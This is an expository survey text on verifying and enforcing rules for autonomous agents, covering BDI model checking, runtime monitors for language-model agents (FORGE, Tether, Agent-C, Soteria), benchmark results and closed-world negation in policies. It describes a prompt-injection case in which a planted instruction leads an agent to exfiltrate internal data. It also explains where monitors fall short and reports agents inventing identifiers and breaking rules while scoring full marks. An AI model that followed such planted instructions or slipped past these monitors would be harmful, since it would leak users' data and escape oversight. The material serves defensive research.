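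The Turing machine built from access rights does not fit within such a bound, because it needs a new subject for every new cell and has to keep all the earlier ones in case the head returns. Verification can therefore handle an endless stream of new objects, but may not be able to handle a memory that keeps growing.

The office assistant's specification is unbounded if it keeps a record of every email, because `sent` gains a new atom each time. But checking that no secret file goes to an outsider only requires examining each email as it goes out, so the specification can delete old records if no other rule uses them. De Giacomo and colleagues also suggest blocking any action that would exceed the bound. This could leave an agent with a full memory unable to act, so they recommend always having an action available that frees up space.

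They also suggest letting facts expire after a fixed number of steps unless the agent refreshes them. This makes sense for a robot's record of where it last saw an item, since someone may have moved it. It would be a bad way to store `secret(payroll)`, because under the closed-world assumption the agent would treat the file as not secret once the fact expired.

### Proving what an agent decides

An agent's program may not comply with its specification, even if the specification has been verified. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) addressed this by checking the code that makes the decisions. Their programs are *belief-desire-intention* agents, which store their beliefs about the world, their long-term goals and the goals they are currently pursuing as explicit data. Each plan has a trigger, a set of required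 beliefs and actions for the agent to take. For example, one plan for a car's cruise control is to accelerate when the agent has the goal of driving at the speed limit and believes it can accelerate.

The agents are written in Gwendolen, a language that runs on Java. The checker, Agent Java PathFinder, runs the agent's actual code on a modified Java system that can return to an earlier point and try another possibility. Dennis and colleagues replaced the agent's surroundings with a program that supplies random inputs. Whenever the agent requests sensor readings, the checker explores every combination of inputs the designers included.

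Their largest example controls satellites that fly in formation. Each satellite has thrusters along three axes, x, y and z, and each thruster has a spare fuel line. The table shows some of the properties they proved, with times on a dual-core laptop:

| Property | Thrusters that may fail | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | none | 33 | 10 s |
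| The same, if changing the fuel line always fixes the thruster | x | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| A satellite eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | x, y, z | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| The leader eventually believes that four satellites have formed a line | none | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| After a square, the leader eventually believes they have formed a line | none | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

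These results also depend on assumptions, for example that a satellite receives a plan when it requests one. The second property covers only the x thruster because including the other two made the check too large. The numbers of states are very small by the standards of ordinary software, and Dennis and colleagues describe the method as very slow. But it found errors in the satellite program that tests in simulation and on physical models had missed. For example, the program did not handle a report of a newly broken thruster that arrived after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre. The team added plans for this and the other unhandled cases.

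Dennis and colleagues deliberately limited the properties in the table to what the agent believes. They prove that the agent never believes that something bad happens, and that it never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. Proving that nothing bad ever happens would require a model of the world, and such models contain assumptions that users of the proof may never see. Dennis and colleagues prefer to prove what the agent decides and then state any assumptions about the world as separate formulas.

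In one example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person trapped under rubble. The checker proves that the robot either believes it has seen the person or eventually believes it has visited every square. Proving that it actually finds the person also requires assuming that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person does not move. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the two might never be in the same square at the same time.

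This is a good way to make assumptions visible, but it weakens the verified property. If the office assistant were a Gwendolen program, the checker could prove that it never emails a secret file to anyone it believes to be an outsider. The proof would still hold if Alice had left for a competitor and nobody had updated the assistant's beliefs.

### Agents that learn

Researchers continue to develop these methods for agents with explicit rules. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes how to translate agent programs automatically into the input language of PRISM, a checker that computes probabilities. It also proposes that agents run such checks while operating to examine the consequences of their choices. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends belief-desire-intention agents partly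 because Agent Java PathFinder can check the code that will run. It suggests translating the verified properties into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can judge whether those properties match the requirements.

Such a checker is much harder to apply to a language model. Dennis and colleagues could list the satellite's possible inputs from its code because the program responds to a short list of beliefs, such as `broken(x)`. A language model's input is text, and if the model distinguishes 100,000 *tokens* (words and word fragments), there are 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. The warehouse robot has infinitely many possible inputs, but its rules treat all items in the same position alike. A language model reads file names, so it may treat `payroll` and `payroll_final` differently even if the same relations are true of both.

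Properties about beliefs are also hard to state for a language model. A Gwendolen agent believes that a thruster is broken if `broken(x)` follows from its stored beliefs, and its plans test whether it does. A language model has no such list of beliefs, and nothing forces its next action to agree with what it wrote, so it may write that a file is secret and then send it anyway. A proof about one version of the model would also not apply to the next, since training changes the numbers that determine its behaviour.

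Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, 2026) searched six databases in May 2026 for work on specifying, verifying and controlling agents built on language models. They included 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plans over a whole task. Their review was rapid and excluded research on verifying neural networks unless it dealt with agents' plans, so relevant work may exist elsewhere, but the gap in the literature on agents is clear.

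Checking a single plan is easier. If a language model lists its actions before taking any of them, a program can compute the expected state after each action and test it against the constraints, as Weld and Etzioni's planner did. The result holds only for that plan, and only if the actions have the effects the program expects.

A company can also verify the software around a language model by treating the model as a source of arbitrary inputs, as Dennis and colleagues treated the satellite's surroundings. Suppose the model can propose any email at any time, and a monitor decides which emails go out. The checker only has to examine the monitor. If the checker proves that no sequence of proposals gets the monitor to send `payroll` to Bob, the result holds for every language model, including one that is following an attacker's instructions. This method can't prove that Alice will ever get her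 report, because the model might never propose sending it.

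## Enforcing rules while a language-model agent runs

A company can enforce a rule on a language model without proving anything about the model, as long as a monitor checks every action the model proposes. Security engineers call such a program a *reference monitor* and have used the idea since the early 1970s to protect files on shared computers.

The simplest monitor for the office assistant would evaluate `allowed(F,R)` whenever the assistant tries to email file F to R. This works for attachments. But if the assistant reads `payroll` and then mentions Alice's salary in a message to Bob, it has sent no file, so the rule for `allowed` does not apply. A monitor can catch this only if it has a record of what the assistant read before writing the message.

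### From a proposed action to a verdict

Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, a monitor that keeps such a history. Its policies are Datalog programs with stratified negation, so every check ends with a single answer. FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result as an *event* and stores them in a graph, with an edge from each event to any event it may have influenced. A tool's result depends on the call that produced it, and a language model's message depends on everything in the history that the model received. If two agents work at the same time and exchange nothing, no edges connect their events, so what one agent reads does not restrict the other.

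An edge in FORGE means only that earlier words may have shaped a message, because FORGE cannot determine which ones did. FORGE can block a harmless action because of an unnecessary edge, or allow a harmful one because an edge is missing.

Some events, such as sending an email, affect the outside world or are sensitive for other reasons. When the agent proposes one of these, FORGE goes through five steps:

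1. It suspends the call before it has any effect and finds the message that led to it.
2. It waits until the policy engine has received every event on which the call depends.
3. It assembles a finite set of facts about the call and its arguments, the user on whose behalf the agent acts, and the earlier events and their dependencies.
4. It applies the policy's rules to these facts until nothing new follows.
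5. If the result contains `deny` for the action, FORGE blocks it and tells the agent why. Otherwise, if the result contains `allow`, FORGE releases the action. If it contains neither, a default chosen in advance decides.

Denial takes precedence, so a rule that lets the agent write to customers cannot override one that protects secrets. The policy has to list everything the agent must not do if the default is "allow", or everything it may do if the default is "deny". Under "deny", a forgotten rule or missing fact is more likely to stop useful work than to allow something harmful.

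The vendor's document from the first section, with its planted instruction, shows how the rules work. Event `v3` is the file system's reply when the agent opens the document. The agent then opens an internal file, whose contents arrive as event `v5`, and proposes an email to an outside address, `v6`. In the notation used for the office assistant, the relevant facts and rules are:

```
untrusted(v3).        sensitive(v5).       external_send(v6).
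depends_on(v6,v3).    depends_on(v6,v5).

tainted(E)    :- untrusted(E).
tainted(E)    :- depends_on(E,D), tainted(D).
has_secret(E) :- sensitive(E).
has_secret(E) :- depends_on(E,D), has_secret(D).
deny(A)       :- external_send(A), tainted(A), has_secret(A).
```

The engine starts with the five facts. The next round adds `tainted(v3)` and `has_secret(v5)`, and the round after that adds `tainted(v6)` and `has_secret(v6)`, because the email depends on both earlier events. The engine then derives `deny(v6)`, and FORGE blocks the email without any program having to recognise the planted instruction as an attack.

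If the agent had opened only the vendor's document, `has_secret(v6)` could not be derived and the rule would not deny the email. If the secret had passed through ten more messages or a second agent, the recursive rules would still have followed it. A rule without recursion could only follow chains up to a fixed length.

The same caution also blocks harmless emails. Once the agent has read both documents, everything it writes with them in its history depends on both, so the policy denies any email to an outsider, even one that contains only "thank you".

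### What FORGE guarantees

If the policy derives `deny` for an action, that action never takes effect. This guarantee depends on the assumptions given in the first section, including two that Palumbo and colleagues call *complete mediation* (the monitor intercepts every relevant action in time) and *faithful observation* (the facts it receives are accurate). A monitor therefore secures the second of the four conditions of a guarantee, that the agent complies with the specification.

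Complete mediation and faithful observation depend on code that FORGE inserts around the functions through which an agent calls models, tools and websites. FORGE covers several common agent frameworks and two libraries for web requests, and Palumbo and colleagues make no guarantees about actions that bypass this code. If a company adds a tool that communicates in a way FORGE doesn't cover, someone has to connect it to the monitor. The graph can also be incomplete if a function starts several tasks at once and their messages are not recorded separately. Finally, the policy must not permit actions that change the policy or the monitor.

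Rules may get some facts by calling outside functions. One of FORGE's policies calls a function to determine whether the user's request authorises a deletion. The engine computes the verdict exactly, but the verdict will be wrong if the function misclassifies the request.

### Security and completed tasks

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while some tool results contain instructions meant to redirect them. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and ran each configuration five times over 97 tasks without an attack and 949 attacked runs.

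They compared two policies. The *information-flow policy*, taken from an earlier system, FIDES, blocks any consequential action once the agent's context contains untrusted content. It also blocks confidential content from going anywhere not already cleared for it. The *provenance policy* checks where each argument of the action came from. If a user asks the agent to pay a particular account, the agent may pay it even after reading an untrusted document, because the account number came from the user. The user must also have asked for that kind of effect. When the request describes a target indirectly, as in "delete the largest file", FORGE finds the largest file and checks that the agent chose it.

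All four configurations below used a simple defence built into AgentDojo, which repeats the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results. All figures are percentages.

| Configuration | Attacks scored as successful | Excluding blocked attempts | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1 | 14.1 | 83.7 | 72.5 |
| Agent limited to tools chosen for the task | 3.1 | 3.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 |
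| FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 33.2 | 34.4 |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9 | 0.2 | 62.5 | 63.8 |

For one type of attack, AgentDojo counts an attempt as a success even if FORGE blocks it, so the second column excludes those cases. The few remaining attacks succeeded through the agent's final answer, for example by getting it to recommend a particular hotel. FORGE did not check final answers in this test because its policies covered only tool calls.

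Both policies provide about the same security, but the provenance policy lets the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks. It still lowers task completion by 21 percentage points when nobody is attacking. In the 151 runs without an attack in which the provenance policy refused something, the agent went on to complete the task only 36 times.

These results come from one older model and a fixed set of attacks that did not adapt to the policies. The provenance policy also contains exceptions for particular tools, such as one for calendar events, so a policy for a new workplace may need similar adjustments to perform equally well.

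The checks themselves are fast. In separate tests on customer service, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond, and typical task times rose by less than 7%. Tasks slow down mainly when a refusal makes the model try again. In a small test with documents at different secrecy levels, tasks took 35% to 104% longer.

### Policies that remember

Many access policies don't depend on what happened earlier. Cedar, Amazon's policy language, decides whether a user may perform an action on a resource. Like FORGE, it gives prohibitions precedence over permissions, and it refuses anything that no policy permits. Palumbo and colleagues note that its evaluation algorithm has been formally verified. They also note that Cedar and similar systems base their decisions on who is asking, which groups they belong to and what is recorded about the resource. The office assistant's original rules would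 be easy to express in such a system.

In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent is allowed to upload a status report to an outside website, but not the company's list of servers. It uploads the report, later copies the server list into the same file, and issues the same upload command again. A policy that considers only the request has to treat both uploads alike, so it cannot allow the first and block the second. *Tether* reports that some newer monitors for agents, including one from Amazon Web Services, consult a history of events. But these monitors keep no lasting labels on files, so a policy has to retrace the data's path over a fixed number of steps.

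Their own monitor, Tether, gives every file a label and updates it with each action. In the simplest case, the labels are "public" and "sensitive". When the agent copies file S to D:

new label of D = stricter of (label of S, label of D's folder)

A single rule permits an upload only if the file is public. It allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the copy made the report sensitive. It would still block the second upload if the data had passed through any number of temporary files.

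Tether is designed for agents that run terminal commands, where one short command can start a program that reads and sends many files. It runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, holds back its network requests, and records its calls to the operating system. It translates this record into a sequence of abstract actions of 11 kinds, such as "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the policy. If the policy permits them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both. When a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them, even if it did not.

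The policy language is written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues used it to prove general facts about their policies, for example that the order of the rules does not affect the verdict and that a denied action leaves all labels unchanged. A company can also prove that its policy ensures a property it chooses, such as "no network access after reading a sensitive file". These proofs cover every possible sequence of abstract actions, but not the translation from the operating system's record into those actions, which Sistla and colleagues tested with large numbers of generated inputs. Users have to trust that translation, the operating system, and the program that records the requests.

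Sistla and colleagues tested one policy on two benchmarks for coding agents:

| Benchmark | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Harmful runs blocked, in scope | Harmless runs blocked, in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 | 218 | 100% | 2.3% |
| LinuxArena | 145 | 1,372 | 100% | 5.0% |

The percentages cover only runs that were "in scope". They leave out runs that involved programs Tether does not trace, such as databases, although Tether can block all contact with those programs. They also leave out harmful runs that broke no rule about the movement of data. For example, labels would not reveal that an agent had written a subtly wrong calculation into a program, because the mistake leaks no data.

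### What a monitor cannot enforce

A monitor can stop the assistant from sending the wrong email, but it cannot make sure that Alice gets her report. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) explains why this is so for monitors that observe only what a program has done so far and can only halt it.

Suppose such a monitor enforces a property, meaning that it halts a run if and only if the run would violate the property. It must decide after finitely many actions, without knowing what would come next, so it can be right to halt only at a point where every possible continuation would violate the property. A property is called a *safety property* if every run that violates it reaches such a point. "No secret file goes to an outsider" is a safety property, because once `payroll` has gone to Bob, no later action can unsend it.

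"Alice eventually gets her report" is a *liveness property*, which requires something good to happen sooner or later. However long Alice has waited, the assistant could still send the report next, so the monitor never observes a violation that would justify halting it. Halting the assistant would also not deliver the report.

Adding a deadline doesn't help much. "Alice gets her report within three hours" is a safety property, since it is false once three hours have passed without the report. But the monitor cannot prevent time from passing. Being a safety property is therefore necessary for this kind of enforcement, but not sufficient.

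Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied more capable monitors, which they called *edit automata*. An edit automaton can suppress an action and let the program continue, as FORGE does, and can also insert actions of its own. Suppose the company wants a log entry for every secret file the assistant sends. A monitor that can only halt the assistant cannot enforce this, because the assistant may send the email and never write the entry. An edit automaton can hold the email until the assistant writes the entry and then release both, or write the entry itself.

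Holding an action back works only if the agent can continue without its result. An email can be delayed, but an agent that asks to read a document needs the contents before it can decide what to do next. Inserting an action works only if the monitor can determine which action to insert. The monitor can easily write a log entry, but if Alice asked for an analysis of last year's sales, only the model can write that analysis.

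### Helping the agent find another action

Since the monitor cannot do the agent's work, the next best thing is to help the model find an action that the rules permit. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, do this while the model is still writing its tool call. Their system, Agent-C, has a small language for rules about the order of calls. One rule for an online shop requires the agent to identify a customer before it opens an order. In first-order logic, with t for a position in the sequence of calls and o for an order, it says roughly:

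∀t ∀o (open(t,o) → ∃t′ (t′ < t ∧ identified(t′, owner(o))))

The customer must therefore own that order. Agent-C looks up the owner in the shop's records when it checks the rule. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and gives the result to an *SMT solver*, a program that tests whether formulas about numbers, text and other data can all be true together. Agent-C allows the call only if the solver confirms that they can, and discards it otherwise.

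If a model's internal probabilities are accessible, Agent-C can go back to the start of the rejected call and have the model generate a different continuation. Companies that sell access to their models usually don't reveal all these probabilities, so for those models Agent-C requests a whole new call, which means processing the prompt again. After a set number of failures, Agent-C records an error that the model can read before its next attempt.

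Agent-C's rules can also require a later action, such as closing every file the agent opens. If the model tries to end a session with a file still open, Agent-C marks the session as ended in error. It detects the missing step but cannot guarantee that the model will take it, as one would expect from Schneider's result.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5. It also raised the share of tasks completed within the rules, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. On the shop tasks, that share rose much more for the smaller model Qwen3-32B, from 25.5% to 53.3%.

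Agent-C considers one call at a time, so it may approve a call that leads to a dead end later. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, have the model write a whole plan first. The plan is a graph in which each step calls a tool and each branch has a condition. For an airline cancellation, the plan might look up the reservation, calculate its age, and cancel it if it is no more than 24 hours old. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then tries to prove three properties:

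- **Tool contracts:** every call satisfies the tool's requirements. If Σ describes everything known at a step, g is the condition on the branch and P is the tool's requirement, then Σ ∧ g must imply P.
- **Progress:** the plan never gets stuck. At a step whose branches have conditions g1 to gn, Σ must imply g1 ∨ ... ∨ gn. The conditions "at most 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours" pass this test because one of them is always true.
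- **Policy:** every path through the plan obeys every rule about the sequence of calls.

The cancellation plan fails the third test because it omits a check that the airline also requires, that the customer has not already taken one of the flights. Dafny finds the omission before the agent calls any tool, and the model gets up to eight attempts to repair the plan. A finished plan may still decline the request, so the proofs do not show that the customer gets a cancellation.

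The model may depart from its plan, and some plans never pass verification, so Soteria also has a runtime monitor that checks each call against the same rules. When the monitor blocks a call, the model can use the remaining steps of the plan to find another way to continue. A plan can also include duties that follow an action. In one benchmark, agents must read a file back after writing it, and Soteria checks in advance that every successful path through the plan includes this step.

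He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks. No run violated a rule, though this mostly confirms that the monitor works, because the same formulas defined a violation. The gains in completed tasks tell us more. With Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, the results were:

| Benchmark | Safe and complete, no enforcement | Best of four comparison methods | Soteria | Cost per task, no enforcement | Cost per task, Soteria |
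|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Shop | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Files and documents | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

The comparison methods include running the model with no enforcement. Soteria costs more in conversations because the model writes a new plan each time the customer replies. The file tasks need only one plan, which keeps the model from wasting steps.

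In He and colleagues' own breakdown, the monitor contributed more to the improvement than verified plans did, although they attribute much of the improvement to the plans. On the airline tasks, they added one component at a time for two smaller models. Verifying the plans raised the share of tasks completed safely by two percentage points for one model and not at all for the other. Dividing plans into reusable parts added 4 and 6 points, and the monitor then added 10 and 24. They did not test the monitor without a plan, so it is unclear how much a plan helps a model that the monitor has blocked.

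### Tasks that end both safe and complete

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much less encouraging results. The researchers intercepted up to 94% of an agent's forbidden actions, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. "Verifier tax" is their term for the extra work that checking causes.

Their study covers 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks from τ-bench, with three runs of each under every condition, or 2,970 runs in all. It uses two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The verifier is not a logic program but the same language model, which receives the rules as text and judges each proposed action. If it rejects three attempts in a row, the last one goes ahead anyway, though this happened in only 28 runs. A separate program then searched the records for violations. The table compares agents without a verifier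 to agents whose verifier had the rules:

| Model and domain | Complete, no verifier | Complete, verifier | Safe and complete, no verifier | Safe and complete, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

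As the last two columns show, almost no tasks ended safe and complete even without the verifier, so blocking actions did not cause the low rates of safe completion, though it did not raise them much either. Agents with a verifier processed between 2.0 and 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without one. By comparison, FORGE's Datalog checks raised average costs by less than 4% on a later version of the same benchmark.

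The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in the shop domain. An audit of the same model's shop runs found that 93.7% contained an invented detail, such as a customer's identity that nobody had supplied. Those violations are hard to reconcile with a verifier that intercepted nearly all forbidden actions. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier that only reads text struggles to establish where an identifier came from.

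Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential empirical finding in their survey, but they rate the certainty of the evidence as very low, the lowest grade on their scale. The finding rests on a single study that nobody has independently replicated. They also report that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on these agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

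Agent-C and Soteria both completed most customer-service tasks within the rules when they used the best models, which suggests that stronger models with formal checks do far better. The comparison isn't exact, because each team defined violations in its own way, and the audit by Sah and colleagues may be stricter. Official benchmark scores don't resolve this because they depend mainly on the final contents of the database. An agent can break a rule along the way and still get full marks. In 1,368 shop runs without FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues found 17 in which the agent broke the rules by looking up products before identifying the customer, and 13 of those runs received full marks.

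Blocking an action can also help an agent complete its task. Palumbo and colleagues found that, across the 33 combinations of airline task and model in which FORGE blocked at least one action, the success rate was 31 percentage points higher with FORGE than without it. Some of the blocked actions, such as cancelling a reservation that did not qualify, would have changed the database in ways that made the task impossible to complete correctly.

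For invented details, Sah and colleagues propose a fixed check that rejects any identifier the agent did not get from an earlier tool result. This is easy to write as a rule:

```
deny(A) :- uses_id(A,I), not retrieved(I).
```

They did not test this check. It would also need an exception for identifiers the customer provides, because the agent has to use an email address or postcode to look up the first record.

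## When missing facts are treated as false

A school bus may cross railway tracks if no train is approaching. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, used this example, which they credit to John McCarthy, to distinguish two ways of writing the condition:

```
cross :- not train.
cross :- -train.
```

With `not train`, the bus crosses if the program can't derive that a train is coming. With `-train`, which uses *strong negation*, it crosses only if the program derives that no train is coming. *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming* calls the `not` version dangerous, because `not train` is also true when something blocks the driver's view. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) adds the case of a broken sensor that sends no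 signal.

Strong negation needs little new machinery. A solver can treat `-train` as an extra atom and add the constraint `:- train, -train.`, so that no stable model contains both. Gomez Alvarez, in *Problem Solving and Search in Artificial Intelligence*, compares several small programs for the crossing, including these four:

| Program | Stable model | Does the bus cross? |
|---|---|---|
| `cross :- not train.` | {cross} | yes |
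| `cross :- -train.` | empty set | no |
| `cross :- -train.` and the fact `-train.` | {cross, -train} | yes |
| `cross :- -train.` and the rule `-train :- not train.` | {cross, -train} | yes |

The rule `-train :- not train` applies the closed-world assumption to trains alone. The bus then behaves as it does under `cross :- not train`, but the assumption is now a line in the program that a colleague can read and object to. Designers can add such a line for each relation whose records are complete and leave it out for the rest.

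The two negations together also allow a third course of action. In *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (2014), the driver crosses given evidence that no train is coming, waits given evidence that one is, and otherwise listens. The office assistant could ask a person in the same situation. These rules replace its old rule for `allowed`:

```
allowed(F,R) :- file(F), person(R), -secret(F).
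allowed(F,R) :- file(F), person(R), -outside(R).
ask(F,R)     :- file(F), person(R), not allowed(F,R), not blocked(F,R).
```

With its original six facts, the assistant refuses to send `payroll` to Bob and asks about the other three file-recipient pairs. Once someone records `-secret(report)` and `-outside(alice)`, it may send the files in all three cases without asking. If someone forgets to record `secret(payroll)`, the assistant asks before sending the file to Bob instead of leaking it.

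However, somebody has to supply the negative facts. A company with 10,000 files, 50 of them secret, needs 9,950 statements that a file is not secret, or rules that imply them. People who receive too many questions may start approving everything. The new rules are also vulnerable to a different mistake, since a false `-secret(payroll)` would release the salaries if nobody had recorded that the file is secret.

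Acting without evidence is sometimes the better choice. Brewka, Strass and Thielscher, in *Declarative Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Knowledge*, describe an agent that takes a taxi to the airport when its car is not at home. If the rule requires proof that the car is elsewhere, an agent that doesn't know where the car is can't use it. If the rule uses `not` instead, the agent takes a taxi, which gets it to the airport wherever the car is. Their elevator with broken call buttons serves the definite requests first, then visits floors where someone might be waiting. An unnecessary taxi ride or stop does little harm, whereas a bus that crosses in front of a train could kill everyone on board.

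### Which missing facts are dangerous

Most policies use `not` because negative facts are hard to collect, so designers need to know which missing facts matter. If `secret(payroll)` is missing from the office assistant's original specification, `blocked(payroll,bob)` can no longer be derived, so `allowed(payroll,bob)` can be, and the assistant may email the salaries to Bob.

Other gaps have the opposite effect. Palumbo and colleagues give an example of a FORGE rule that denies protected calls without an approval:

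```
deny(A) :- protected_call(A), not has_approval(A).
```

If an approval is missing from the record, FORGE blocks a legitimate action, but the person who wanted the action will probably complain and someone will correct the record. If Bob wrongly receives `payroll`, he is unlikely to complain, so this more dangerous mistake lasts longer.

Counting negations shows which way a gap works. In rules without `not`, extra facts can only add conclusions, so a missing fact can only remove them. Each `not` between the fact and the decision reverses this. A missing fact therefore loosens a policy when it supports a denial through an even number of negations, including zero, or a permission through an odd number. A *spurious* fact, one that is recorded but false, has the opposite effect:

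| The fact supports | Negations | If the fact is missing | If the fact is spurious | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a denial | even | looser | stricter | `protected_call` in the rule for `deny` |
| a denial | odd | stricter | looser | `has_approval` in the rule for `deny` |
| a permission | even | stricter | looser | `person` in the original rule for `allowed` |
| a permission | odd | looser | stricter | `secret`, which supports `allowed` through `not blocked` |

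The count can reveal dependencies that are easy to miss. Suppose that managers can withdraw their approvals:

```
has_approval(A) :- approved(A,M), manager(M), not revoked(A,M).
```

The policy can let an action through when a fact is missing, even though the rule for `deny` blocks whatever nobody has approved. Because `revoked` now supports `deny` through two negations, an action goes ahead if the withdrawal of its approval is missing from the records. It also goes ahead if its `protected_call` fact is missing. The policy is safe only if the company keeps complete lists of its protected calls and of withdrawn approvals.

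A program can do this count using the same arrows between relations that it uses to test for stratification. Designers can use the result to see what to check in each list. In the office assistant's original rules, `secret` and `outside` must have no missing entries, while `file` and `person` must have no false ones. Designers can also see that an attacker would try to remove a label or forge an approval.

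Sometimes designers have to count negations for individual atoms, because atoms of the same relation can affect a decision in opposite ways. In the event calculus, Bob's departure and his hiring are both `happens` atoms. The permission to send him `payroll` depends on his departure through one negation, because leaving makes him an outsider, so a missing departure record loosens the policy. The permission depends on his hiring through two negations, because being hired ends a status that would block him. If nobody records the hiring, Bob has to wait for his files. The company should therefore check its records of departures more carefully than its records of arrivals. If a decision depends on a single atom through both odd and even numbers of negations, counting cannot show how a missing record would affect it, and the designers have to examine the cases separately.

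### Permissions that lapse

Reasoning with `not` is *non-monotonic*, meaning that a new fact can remove a conclusion, as the record of Bob's rehiring did in the event calculus. Apt and Bol (1994), in *Logic Programming and Negation*, trace the study of such reasoning to attempts to capture common sense. In the original specification, the assistant may send the report to Bob today. If someone adds `secret(report)` tomorrow, the assistant loses that permission, although its proof was correct when it made it.

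A monitor that stores its verdicts to save time can therefore release a file based on an outdated permission. It needs to evaluate the rules again just before the action, unless the relevant facts are guaranteed not to have changed. Stored prohibitions are safer. The atom `blocked(payroll,bob)` can be derived without `not`, so it stays true no matter what facts people add and can become false only if someone removes a fact.

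Removing a fact also needs care. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates* considers what to record after a train has passed the crossing. If the program replaces `train` with `-train`, the bus crosses, although a second train may be coming. Knowing that one train has gone justifies only removing `train`, after which the driver should listen. Under the rule `cross :- not train`, even removing `train` would send the bus across. Similarly, when one reason for keeping a file secret no longer applies, another may still apply.

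### When one of two people is an outsider

Suppose the fact `outside(bob)` is not in the specification, and the security team knows only that Alice or Bob is an outsider:

outside(alice) ∨ outside(bob)

Neither atom follows from this formula, so Reiter's closed-world assumption makes both false, which contradicts the formula. Reiter noticed this problem and proved that it can't arise when the facts and rules contain no negation and have no "or" in their heads.

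Datalog avoids the contradiction because it can't state that one of the two is an outsider without saying which. But an administrator who can't enter "Alice or Bob" may enter nothing, and the assistant may then send `payroll` to both of them. This mistake is harder to catch than a contradiction, which a program can detect.

Answer set programming does allow "or" in the head of a rule. The formula above then has two stable models, one where Alice is the outsider and one where Bob is. A monitor that requires a permission to hold in every stable model will send `payroll` to neither. But no stable model has both as outsiders, because stable models contain no more true atoms than necessary. If a rule blocks a document only when both are outsiders, the monitor will release that document, even though both could be outsiders.

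Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, distinguishes a *state of affairs*, which settles every question, from a *belief state*, which is a collection of states of affairs that the agent considers possible. If each of two people may or may not be an outsider, there are four states of affairs and 2^4 − 1 = 15 non-empty belief states. In a program without strong negation, a stable model makes every unlisted atom false, so it can represent only the four belief states in which the agent knows whether each person is an outsider.

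With strong negation, a single model can represent each person as an outsider, an insider or unknown, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible belief states about Alice and Bob. None of the nine expresses "Alice or Bob is an outsider", because that belief rules out only the case where both are insiders, and no list of separate facts about Alice and Bob does that.

### When the assumption is reasonable

The closed-world assumption is often correct. A company's payroll list, like the airline's timetable in the first section, is normally complete, because an employee missing from it does not get paid and will report the omission.

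An agent's own log can be just as reliable. If every email the assistant sends passes through a monitor that records it, and `sent(payroll,bob)` is not in the log, then the assistant did not send Bob the file. This holds only for actions that the monitor intercepts, so Alice may still have forwarded the file.

The assumption is also relatively safe for a list of permissions when the system refuses anything not listed, as Amazon's Cedar does. But an administrator tired of complaints about missing permissions may grant people far more than they need.

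Defaults save people work too. In the household wiring example in *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, users report only the switches that are up and the circuit breakers that are faulty. The program treats the other switches as down and the other breakers as working. Users must report every exception, because the program also treats a switch that nobody checked as down.

The assumption is much harder to justify for secrecy labels. Employees have to remember to add them, and a file without a label still works normally for everyone who uses it.

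### Closing only part of the world

An agent can apply the closed-world assumption only to records it has reason to believe are complete. Oren Etzioni, Keith Golden and Daniel Weld developed this approach for their Softbot, a program that carried out users' requests with Unix commands and internet services. The Softbot could not assume that it knew about every file on a computer. But without closed-world reasoning, it could never conclude that it had found all the files in a folder, and it kept gathering information it already had.

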